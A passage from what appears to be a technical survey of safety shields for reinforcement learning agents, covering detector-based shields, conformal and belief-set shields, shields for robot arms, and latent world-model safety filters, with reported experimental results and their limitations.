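But the critic can learn about danger only from accidents. Its estimate for row 3 of the slope depends on its estimate for row 2, which depends on its estimate for row 1, which becomes meaningful only after a robot has fallen into the lava. Until then, nothing in the data distinguishes the slope from the dry path. If the rows are equally slippery, a model-based shield can calculate the risk before the first fall, using the lava's position from the specification and the chance of sliding estimated from harmless slides higher up.

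The critic also provides no confidence interval. After 100 safe trials its estimate may be close to zero, even though the data support only an upper bound of about 3%, and for states unlike any in the data its output can be anything. The learned estimates in *ProSh*, *RECREG* and option shielding share this weakness. Ascari and colleagues found that training the network beforehand helps, but someone has to collect the training data without the network's protection.

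## Getting object positions from camera images

Every object model described so far, whether written by people or learned by software, takes numerical positions and speeds as input. A camera produces pixels, which a program has to convert into a statement such as "obstacle 16 m ahead" before a shield can use them. If that statement is wrong, the shield checks the action against the wrong situation, and the safety proof doesn't apply because it covers only correct symbolic states.

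Early experiments avoided this problem by reading the symbolic state from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for the shield in their 2017 *Seaquest* test, where only the agent had to work from the screen. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. Both rules depend only on the submarine's own depth, oxygen and passengers, so the shield never had to locate the objects that the submarine must avoid or destroy. A robot has no simulator state to read, and it usually needs a shield because of the objects around it.

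### A detector in front of the shield

Hunt and colleagues put an object detector between the camera and the shield, a neural network that divides a greyscale image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels. For each cell and each kind of object, it estimates the probability that the cell contains the centre of such an object. It reports an object wherever this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher one. Two further outputs correct the object's position within the cell. The detector then outputs a list of object types and coordinates.

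The training images are synthetic. Hunt and colleagues started with one picture of each object and one of the background. Their software pasted the objects onto the background at random positions, rotating and flipping some of them. Those positions served as the labels, so nobody had to label images from each environment by hand. The agent also didn't have to act in the environment to collect images.

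During learning, the shield runs the detector on the current image and puts the coordinates into a formula that a theorem prover has already verified, such as the braking inequality. The agent still learns from the whole image, so the detector has to find only the objects that affect safety, which reduces the amount of labelling. If the agent earns its reward by collecting things, it can learn to recognise them on its own.

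The safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its true position, and the designer knows an upper limit on the number of objects.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and after any sequence of safe actions it still has at least one safe action.
3. The object model allows every transition that can really happen.
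4. A simplified description of the controller, such as "brake when too close to a hazard, otherwise do anything", covers everything the agent's actions can do.

Hunt and colleagues tested the system in four simulated environments. In one, the agent collects Xs for a reward of 1 each and loses 1 for touching an O. In another, a car has to follow the car in front without hitting it or falling too far behind. In the goal-finding task, the agent has to reach a green circle without touching any red ones, and a collision ends the episode. In the fourth, the agent gets a reward for picking up pieces of mess. Hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new mess in its place, so the agent could earn more by crashing and cleaning up.

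The table compares the learning algorithm PPO with and without a shield. All figures are medians over at least four runs, and unsafe actions are totalled over all of training.

| Task | Unsafe actions, no shield | Unsafe actions, shield | Final reward, no shield | Final reward, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal-finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
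| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The shield reduced reward very little, if at all, and nearly doubled it in the car task. The last two rows are weaker evidence about reward, because neither agent learned those tasks well. One of them, the cleaning task, was meant to show that a shield stops an agent from gaining reward by crashing. The shield did stop the crashes, but the unshielded agent got no more reward than the shielded one, so it apparently hadn't learned to gain reward that way.

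The zeros show that a detector and a verified check can work together when their assumptions hold. The scenes made this easy because a program draws each object the same way every time, at a constant size, so the pasted training images look much like the images the detector receives in use. Hunt and colleagues also took the object models for the last three tasks from earlier verification work. We can't tell from these results how the system would handle rain, shadows, half-hidden objects or kinds of objects missing from the training images. Hunt and colleagues suggest making the detector robust against images designed to fool it as the next step.

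### Small errors and missing objects

A shield can account for a position error if the maximum error is known. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and the detector reports a gap of 17.6 m to an obstacle, which may be up to 0.5 m too large. Accelerating until the next decision and then braking fully requires 17.35 m. The true gap may be only 17.1 m, so the shield has to block acceleration. If it allowed the car to accelerate and the true gap was 17.1 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. Coasting until the next decision and then braking fully requires only 15 m, so the shield still allows coasting.

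The 0.5 m has to cover the errors in both positions. If the detector can misplace the car and the obstacle by 0.25 m each, the estimated gap between them can be wrong by 0.5 m.

Noise can also violate a requirement set by Hunt and colleagues, that the object model must allow the step from each detected state to the next. Their proof doesn't address this problem. Suppose the car hasn't moved, but a stationary obstacle is detected 20 m away in one image and 20.3 m away in the next. The obstacle seems to have moved away, which a model with a fixed obstacle doesn't allow, even though both errors are within the permitted range.

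The induction works if it tracks the true gap instead of the detected one. Suppose the true gap is 17.4 m and the detector reports 17.9 m. After subtracting 0.5 m, the shield allows the car to accelerate. Half a second later the true gap is 12.15 m, and the car needs 12.1 m to stop. If the detector now reports 11.65 m, subtracting the margin leaves 11.15 m, and even braking fails the test. Braking is still safe, because the car is in the true safe set. The algorithm of Hunt and colleagues chooses at random among the actions that pass, and here none do, so the shield also needs a rule that the car brakes when no action passes.

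Speed needs a separate margin for error. If the car is actually moving at 10.5 m/s instead of 10, accelerating requires 18.7 m. A car can measure its own speed from its wheels, but it has to estimate another car's speed by comparing images. If each position can be off by 0.5 m, a speed estimated from two images half a second apart can be off by 2 m/s.

A single value of $\varepsilon$ is also too simple for a real camera. Suppose a program estimates distance from the height of a car in the image, and a car 15 m away is 100 pixels tall. If the program measures 99 pixels, it overestimates the distance by 15 cm. At 60 m the same car is 25 pixels tall, and measuring one pixel too few gives an estimate of 62.5 m. A margin large enough for distant objects would make the shield very conservative around nearby ones, so the margin should grow with distance.

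A safety margin doesn't help when the detector misses an object. The shield tests each action only against the hazards on the detector's list, so if the obstacle isn't listed, there is no gap from which to subtract the 0.5 m margin, and every action passes. One missed image can cause a collision. At 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m, the shield should allow only braking. If the obstacle drops off the list for one decision and the agent accelerates, the gap half a second later is 6.75 m. Even if the detector has found the obstacle again by then and the car brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 7.3 m/s.

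Such gaps matter even when they are rare. At two images a second, a detector that misses an object in one image out of a thousand would lose an object that is always in view about seven times an hour. The detector of Hunt and colleagues can lose an object in two ways. The object's probability can fall below 0.5, or the centres of two objects of the same kind can lie in neighbouring cells, in which case only the one with the higher probability remains. Their first assumption rules out both. Detecting an object that isn't there usually does less harm, since it only makes the shield brake unnecessarily.

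### When an image fits several states

With a margin, the shield treats the measured gap as a range of possible gaps and checks the worst one. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, similarly produces a set of possible states from the output of any network that classifies images. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a shield that allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

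The sets come from a calibration step with labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. The software scores each image as one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state, then finds a threshold that nearly all the scores stay below. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is within the threshold. The set usually has one member if the network gives one state a high probability, and several if the probability is spread across states.

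In the test, a small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimated the robot's state from a camera image, choosing from five sideways positions and three headings, which gives 15 states. The robot could go straight, left or right, and each command worked with probability 0.9. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images and set aside 15% of them, or 825, for calibration. The standard rule for 99% confidence then takes the 818th smallest score as the threshold, so only seven images score above it, and only three score above the threshold for 99.5% confidence.

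Sometimes the shield allows no action at all. Suppose the aircraft is near the left edge and the set contains both "pointing left" and "pointing right". If it is pointing left, it has to turn right, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left rotates it too far. But if it is pointing right, turning right rotates it too far, so no command is acceptable in both states. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and end the run there. They suggest that a real system could take another picture, halt or call a human operator.

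Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% made the sets larger, so the aircraft left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. The conformal shield completed more runs at 95% than an ordinary shield that used the network's best guess, but fewer at the higher levels because it got stuck so often. The ordinary shield never got stuck, since each individual state had at least one permitted action. The results appear only as curves, without exact figures.

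The method's guarantees are weaker than its name suggests. Scarbro and colleagues prove that limiting the risk of each step also limits the risk of a whole run, provided that the aircraft starts safely and never gets stuck. But the risk can build up as it would over independent steps, so a 10% limit per step, the strictest they tested, only limits the risk over 30 steps to 96%. The guarantee also holds only when perception is perfect.

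In their abstract, Scarbro and colleagues promise "local safety" when perception is imperfect, meaning that after each permitted action there is very probably still a way to keep the risk low, assuming that perception is perfect from then on. In the body of the paper, they leave the proof to future work. The proof is difficult because conformal prediction requires the calibration images to resemble those the robot sees in use. They took the images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but a shielded robot spends its time in different places. They propose running the shielded robot, collecting new images and calibrating again, possibly several times.

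The 99% also applies to each image separately. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 sets misses the true state would be 26%. A miss doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because an action that is safe in the wrong state may also be safe in the true one.

### Remembering what the camera has lost

Checking each possible state separately can also lead an agent into a trap. Suppose a robot stands above a steep ramp that ends in two doors. A deep shaft lies behind one of them, and the robot can't find out which. Rolling down the ramp looks acceptable in either case, because a robot that knew where the shaft was would take the other door. But at the bottom, neither door is acceptable in both cases, and the robot can't get back up.

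Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, avoid this by building the shield for sets of states instead of single states. The shield keeps track of every state that fits all the observations and actions so far. After an action, it works out where each state in the set could lead, then removes the results that don't fit the new observation:

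$$B'=\{\,s' : s'\text{ can follow some }s\in B\text{ after action }a,\text{ and can produce observation }z\,\}.$$

Here $B$ is the old set and $B'$ the new one. This shield permits an action only if, from every set the action could lead to, the agent can stay safe without knowing which member is the true state. At the top of the ramp, it blocks the robot from going down.

The update also lets the shield keep track of objects after they are hidden from the camera. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a detector that looks at one image at a time stops reporting the pedestrian. The set that Carr and colleagues use would still contain every place behind the van that the pedestrian could have reached.

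Carr and colleagues prove that if a shield only has to avoid forbidden states, the object model doesn't need probabilities and may include impossible transitions, as long as it includes every possible one. (The sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the definition and the theorem agree.) They also want the agent to reach its goal, which requires knowing exactly which transitions are possible. The agent then eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long that takes.

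They tested the shield on six small grid tasks in which the agent can't see everything. In one of them, the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it. The agent can see only two cells in each direction, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one recorded run, the shield blocked moves to the south and east because the robot might have been able to catch the agent there. The agent scanned instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

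Across the six tasks, the unshielded agent averaged 3,153 violations per task over 5,000 training episodes and another 1,023 after training. The shielded agent had none in either phase. Giving the agent the set of possible states without blocking any actions helped it learn faster but didn't make it safe. Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Switching it off suddenly led to 1,867 violations in the rest of training, while phasing it out led to 27.

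Working with sets of states can require a lot of computation. A task with 270 states, one of the smallest in the study, has up to $2^{270}$ (about $10^{81}$) sets of states. Most of these sets never occur, and the shields took no more than a few minutes to compute, but road traffic has far more states than the grids in the study.

Camera images are harder to handle because the model must specify which observations each state can produce. This takes one line of code for a robot that sees two cells in each direction, but Scarbro and colleagues consider it infeasible for pictures of a taxiway. Using the detector's list as the observation makes the model simpler but brings back the problem of missed objects. If the detector can overlook an obstacle, its list can be empty whether the road is clear or blocked. A worst-case shield would then always have to allow for an obstacle, so it would never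 let the car set off.

### Late images and uncertain detections

The shield can use the same set of possible states to handle images that arrive late. Suppose the latest image is half a second old and shows a stationary obstacle 25 m ahead. The shield has a record of the car coasting at 10 m/s since then, so it can calculate that the gap is now 20 m. The delay adds no uncertainty here, because the object model gives the exact change in distance. But if a pedestrian can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction and the image is 1.5 seconds old, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 m of the position in the image. The shield has to find an action that is safe for all those positions.

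Cano Córdoba and colleagues published shields of this kind in 2023, and the driving tests with delayed observations described earlier used them. The shields' guarantee holds only if the delay has an upper limit.

A shield needs probabilities to avoid stopping every time the detector lists no objects. In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced probabilistic logic shields, which take the sensor's uncertainty as an input. The designer writes rules such as "accelerating is unsafe if there is an obstacle ahead", and a detector supplies the probability that the obstacle is there. The shield then reweights the agent's actions by how safe they are, as option shielding does with longer behaviours.

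Suppose the agent would accelerate with probability 60% and brake with probability 40%, and the detector gives a 90% chance of an obstacle close ahead. Accelerating has a 10% chance of being safe and braking has a 100% chance, so the shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 13%. The chance of a crash drops from 54% to about 12%.

When the chance of an obstacle is 20%, the adjustment only lowers the probability of accelerating from 60% to 55% and the chance of a crash from 12% to 11%. A fixed threshold on risk would have blocked accelerating. The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities from the detector. If the detector assigns a 1% chance to an obstacle that is really there, the shield barely changes the agent's choice.

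### Robot arms that have to touch things

A car's shield can treat every object as an obstacle because a car should touch nothing, but a robot arm that has to pick up a cup must touch the cup, the table under it and perhaps the shelf where it belongs. Two systems from 2026 add a shield to an already trained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In both systems, the shield works out from the images which objects the arm may touch.

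Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, find the target using the network's attention heads. Each head assigns every patch of the image a weight, which determines how strongly that patch influences the result. They recorded all the heads during four simulated episodes and found that a few put most of their weight on the object the arm was about to approach. They used the strongest one in all their experiments.

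At every step, a separate network marks all the movable objects in the image. For each object $i$, the shield adds up the attention inside its outline over the last few images and divides by the area of the outline:

$$d_i=\frac{\text{total attention on object }i}{\text{total area of object }i\text{ in the images}}.$$

Without the division, a large object could get the highest value just because it covers more patches. If one object's value is clearly higher than the rest, the shield treats that object as the target and everything else as obstacles. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle, including the one the arm is supposed to pick up.

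The shield represents the gripper and each object as an ellipsoid. It fits the shapes at the start of an episode, using a depth camera, and afterwards updates only their positions. Then it looks for the movement closest to the proposed one that doesn't bring the gripper towards any obstacle too quickly. If $h$ is the separation between the gripper and an obstacle, the rule is

$$h_{t+1}\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h_t.$$

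With $\gamma=0.2$, for example, a separation of 10 cm may shrink to no less than 8 cm in the next step. Engineers call this rule a control barrier function. If no movement satisfies the rule for all obstacles, the arm stops.

Park and colleagues tested the shield on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles, and added moving obstacles. They compared the shield with one that gets the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start of each episode and never updates it. This imitates earlier systems, whose vision models were too slow to run at every step. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks. Each cell shows the share of episodes with a collision, followed by the share in which the robot completed the task without one.

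| Obstacle | No shield | Position fixed at the start | Position updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 87.6%; 11.5% | 17.8%; 63.1% | 23.6%; 59.9% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0%; 20.0% | 23.9%; 55.6% | 31.3%; 53.8% |
| Moving | 76.3%; 21.4% | 70.8%; 25.5% | 26.9%; 55.8% |

With still obstacles, the updated shield did slightly worse than the fixed one, which had exact information from the simulator. With moving obstacles, the updated shield's collision rate was 44 percentage points lower, because the fixed shield was protecting places the obstacles had left.

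The robot still had collisions in more than a quarter of the episodes, far more than a safety proof would allow. Park and colleagues call their rule a practical margin and don't claim a formal certificate. The shield protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can hit things. Errors in the depth images can make an ellipsoid too small, and the tracking can confuse two objects when one hides the other. The timing is also tight, since the shield's computations took 49.3 milliseconds per step and the robot needs a new command every 50 milliseconds.

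Using the network's attention also gives up an advantage of ordinary shields, whose guarantee holds however badly the agent behaves, because what counts as an obstacle now depends on what the agent is aiming for. If the network wrongly heads for a vase and its attention is on the vase, the shield won't treat the vase as an obstacle. The attention is also a worse guide when the network is doing badly. In the 80 episodes that Park and colleagues analysed, a randomly chosen successful run would have more attention on the target early on than a randomly chosen failed run 89% of the time.

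*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the target from the instruction instead. For "put the carrot in the bowl", a vision-language model names the carrot as the target and the bowl as the destination. Another network finds both in the image, and a depth camera converts the image into points in space. The shield removes the points that belong to the robot and identifies the surface under the carrot. It then makes one list of obstacles for the gripper and another for the object it carries, leaving out whatever each is allowed to touch. All other points remain obstacles, including those no network has recognised.

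This reverses the effect of a missed object. In the system of Hunt and colleagues, the shield can't account for an object that the detector misses. In CarryOn, an unrecognised object still blocks the arm as long as the depth camera detects its surface, so if the software fails to recognise the carrot, the arm can't pick it up. The dangerous error is exempting too much, such as when the carrot's outline includes part of a glass beside it and the shield lets the gripper touch that part.

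Like other look-ahead shields, this one needs a model of how the arm responds to commands. The gripper doesn't jump to the commanded position but moves there gradually, according to

$$\ddot p=\omega^2(p^{\text{goal}}-p)-2\omega\dot p,$$

where $p$ is its position, $p^{\text{goal}}$ the commanded position and $\omega$ a number that describes how fast the arm reacts. If $\omega$ is 10 per second, a gripper that starts from rest covers only 9% of the commanded distance in the first twentieth of a second. A gripper that is already moving carries on for a while after the command changes.

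The network proposes several actions at a time. The shield simulates them in order and finds the first step at which the gripper or the carried object would come too close to an obstacle. It lets the arm carry out only the actions before that step. If even the first action is too dangerous, the arm moves a short way up and away from the nearest obstacle, and the shield starts again with a new image. The simulation covers only the movement of the arm and its load, so it treats a hand reaching into the scene as an obstacle fixed at its current position.

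Wang and colleagues report that their initial network violated the safety constraints in 71.1% of episodes. Additional training on 19,664 safe demonstrations reduced this to 52.6%, and adding CarryOn to the retrained network reduced it to 6.1%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues because the tests differ. The results suggest that checking each movement against the geometry of the scene can prevent many violations that remain after training on safe examples. A 6.1% violation rate would still be far too high for a robot working next to people.

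## Learning the model from images

The shields for robot arms turn images into shapes and positions, then apply geometric rules that people wrote. That works for avoiding a cup. But for keeping sweets from spilling out of an open bag, nobody has a short list of quantities that determines when they spill, or equations for how those quantities change. A world model learns both how to describe the scene and how to predict changes in that description. The perception step and the object model are then both neural networks, and errors in either can invalidate the shield's check.

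### From images to latent states

Suppose the car approaching the obstacle has only a camera. The first part of its world model, the encoder, compresses each image into a latent state, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A third network labels latent states as safe or unsafe. To check whether the car may accelerate, the shield encodes the current image, runs the transition model for several steps and checks the labels of the predicted states, without having to generate future images.

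The latent state doesn't have to contain a separate number for the gap or the speed. The information may be spread over many numbers, so the shield can't put the gap and speed into the braking inequality, and an engineer can't easily check whether the world model has the gap right.

The Dreamer family of learning agents, which most of the shields below build on, uses a latent state with two parts. The first part, $h_t$, summarises what has happened so far, and the second, $z_t$, describes what the past doesn't determine:

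$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t).$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $o_t$ is the current image. The network $q$ uses the image to estimate the second part, and $p$ estimates it without the image. Training pushes the two estimates together, so $p$ learns to predict what the next image would add. The shield uses $p$ for its simulations because future images don't exist yet. Both estimates are random, so simulating the same action several times can give different futures.

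During training, two more networks reconstruct the image and the reward from the latent state. Reconstructing the image trains the encoder to keep what is visible, including things that don't affect the reward.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced this kind of shield in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* and called it latent shielding. During training, the environment provides a label after every step that shows whether the agent has just violated the safety specification. The label network learns to predict these labels from latent states. The shield then checks each proposed action like this:

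```
accept_by_sampling(latent, action, N, H, threshold):
    unsafe_runs = 0
    repeat N times:
        simulate the action, then H - 1 steps of the agent's policy
        if any predicted state has the label "unsafe":
            unsafe_runs = unsafe_runs + 1
    return unsafe_runs / N <= threshold
```

If the action fails the check, the shield tries the other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent takes a random action, which would be a much worse fallback for a car than braking. The agent also receives a negative reward whenever it violates the specification or the shield intervenes.

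In the main test, a robot moves through a grid that contains targets and unsafe squares. It receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder compresses to 230. To check an action, the shield simulates 20 runs of two steps each. According to the text, the threshold for unsafe runs falls from 50% to 12.5% during training, although the list of settings gives 15%. At 12.5%, the shield accepts an action if two of the 20 runs are unsafe and rejects it if three are.

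At the start of training, the label network is useless and may label every state unsafe, in which case the shield blocks the exploration that would correct it. He and colleagues therefore leave the shield off for the first 10 episodes of 500 steps, then use it in every third episode, later in every second, and in every episode after episode 30. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule earned consistently more reward than agents with the shield on from the start.

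He and colleagues compared their agent with an unshielded one and with one that used a look-ahead shield connected to the true simulator. They also tested a simulated car that has to stop as close as possible to a cliff. The car receives its distance from the cliff and its speed as two numbers, so this test doesn't involve images. At each step, its controls may stick and repeat the previous action. The table gives averages over five training runs.

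| Task | Test violations per episode: no shield | Learned model | True simulator | Training violations: no shield | Learned model | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Newly generated grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 157.6 | 91.8 | 80.4 |

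In both kinds of grid, the learned shield cut violations after training to less than a seventh of what they were without it. It helped much less during training. In the generated grids, violations during training fell by only 8%, well within the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the shield made training there safer. The shield with the true simulator prevented every violation in the grids. It didn't prevent them all in the car task, probably because the controls stick at random and the shield can only look a limited distance ahead.

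A learned shield can't prevent early violations, because its label network, like a safety critic, has to learn from examples of them. If every recorded state is safe, a network that always outputs "safe" fits the data perfectly. A person, by contrast, can write the rule "the gap must stay above zero" without having recorded a crash. He et al. call the early violations a necessary sacrifice unless the designer can train the network beforehand, which requires recordings of violations from another source. They also found that the world model of the agent shielded with the true simulator predicted future images less accurately than that of their own agent. They suggest that the simulator-shielded agent had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never entered one.

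### Looking past the simulated steps

Simulating more steps extends the shield's look-ahead horizon, but a learned model becomes less reliable with every step because each prediction starts from the errors of the last. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli simulate 15 steps and use a safety critic for what comes after. Their approximate model-based shielding, published later the same year, works in the same way. Instead of the probability of a violation, this critic estimates the total future cost under the agent's current policy, where a violation costs $C$ and everything else costs nothing. Two critics train side by side, and the shield uses the lower estimate to avoid being too cautious. The cost of a simulated run is

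$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t+\min\{v_1(\hat s_H),\,v_2(\hat s_H)\},$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the critics' estimates for the last simulated state. A violation within $T$ steps costs at least $\gamma^{T-1}C$ after discounting, so the shield counts a run as safe if its cost is lower than that. With $H=15$ and $T=30$, the critics double the look-ahead horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.

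The critics estimate an average, so the shield can miss a violation that is possible but not certain. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the first version, the limit for 30 steps is $0.97C$. Suppose a simulated run ends in a state from which the agent has a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards. An accurate critic gives that state a value of about $0.5C$, which is below the limit, so the run counts as safe. The shield would accept the action even if every simulated run ended this way.

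The shield simulates 512 runs per decision and accepts an action only if at least 99% of them are safe, so it tolerates up to five unsafe runs. Otherwise a backup policy takes over. This policy is also learned, by minimising predicted cost, so it's unreliable early in training. A designer who already has a trusted backup, such as braking, can use that instead.

The earlier formula for the number of simulated runs assumed an exact model. Goodall and Belardinelli also prove a version for a learned one. To estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps within an error $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, the shield needs

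$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

runs, four times as many as before. The bound also requires the model's one-step predictions to be accurate in every state. The total variation distance, which measures how much probability the model assigns to the wrong next states, may be at most $\varepsilon/n$. With $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $n=30$, that is 0.3%. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

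For small environments, they calculate how much data would be enough to establish that accuracy. For a robot on a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, their formula gives about 11 million trials of each action in a state to get an error of 0.3% with 95% confidence. Fewer trials might suffice, but the proof is still far from applying to an Atari game, where the agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice.

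When the model is learned from images, an accurate prediction of the next latent state provably implies an accurate prediction of the next true state. The proof assumes that the latent state keeps everything the past images and actions reveal about the true state. Dreamer's training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five Atari games, using labels based on safety properties that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote by hand. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The agent penalized for safety violations used the same world model and adjusted the penalty automatically.

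| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, cost penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

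The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in *Enduro* and 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. But in *Enduro*, two agents with neither a world model nor a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent, 108,000 and 129,012. Every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. In the earlier study, also based on single runs, the shield cut violations in *Seaquest* from 15,697 to 4,889 but lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040. The later jump in the *Seaquest* score may therefore be largely due to chance or to the newer version of Dreamer.

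### Finding the states that lead to failure

A critic of this kind depends on how the agent currently behaves. If the agent drives recklessly, almost every state looks dangerous, including states from which a careful driver could stop easily. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, finds out what the best possible behaviour could achieve. It starts with a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures, and computes

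$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. When $\ell$ is the car's gap to the obstacle, $V(s)$ is the stopping margin from the loop-invariant proof, and the safe set consists of the states where $V(s) \ge 0$.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this equation to latent states, with a classifier in place of the margin. People or a simulator label recorded images as safe or failed, so nobody has to describe the failure in equations. Training pushes the classifier's output above a small positive number for safe images and below the negative of that number for failed ones. The latent states with a negative output form the learned failure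 set.

The latent state has too many dimensions for an exact solution, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates the value function on simulated steps inside the world model. Because the steps are simulated, this training causes no accidents beyond those already in the recordings. It also produces a backup policy, which takes the action leading to the highest value. The shield, which Nakamura and colleagues call a latent safety filter, predicts one step ahead and switches to the backup policy if the predicted value is too low. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation uses their average value, which a rare failure can leave almost unchanged. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sampling several next states and using the lowest value instead.

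The first test used a problem with a known correct answer, in which a simulated car travels at a constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. Using camera images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A comparison method that learned from the exact positions wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the image-based backup policy avoided it 240 times and the comparison method avoided it 246 times.

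When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the training data, the filter became more cautious and classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car. Missing data can also make a filter less cautious, for example if the recordings contain no icy roads.

In the second test, a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but mustn't knock them over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fall until step 28. Over 50 runs, blocks fell in 36% without the filter and in 20% with it, and the arm completed all the other runs. A safety critic with a risk threshold of 0.1 reduced falls to 28%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced them to 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

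The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Lifting the bag by its closed end tips the sweets out. To train the world model, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and labelled the failures by hand. They trained an agent to lift the bag by the closed end, using demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the sweets inside.

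Without the filter, this agent spilled sweets in about 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and only a single sweet in three of those. An agent trained on careful lifts spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't make its results worse. The same filter also worked for a human operator. It stopped the operator from jerking the bag upwards and slowed sideways movements without forbidding them.

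The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with two of three kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think the encoder encoded the bags as similar, but the transition model had not been trained on any that move this way. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

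A new constraint normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2026), makes the constraint an input to the filter, so an image can specify at run time what the robot has to avoid. This removes the need for retraining, but one image can be ambiguous. A picture of sweets on a wooden table doesn't specify whether the robot must avoid spilling sweets or anything lying on that table.

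### When two situations share a latent state

If the encoder produces the same latent state for a clear road and for a road with a grey obstacle on grey asphalt, every network that uses this latent state gives the same answer in both situations. The shield then either lets the car accelerate into the obstacle or blocks acceleration even on a clear road. Training the label network further can't help, because the encoder has already discarded the difference.

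An encoder can lose a difference between images, such as whether an obstacle is present, without any obvious sign in training. Some world models don't reconstruct images and learn only to predict the next latent state, and leaving out an obstacle can make that prediction easier.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much caution the lost information causes. They sort recorded steps, each labelled as safe or as a hazard, into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

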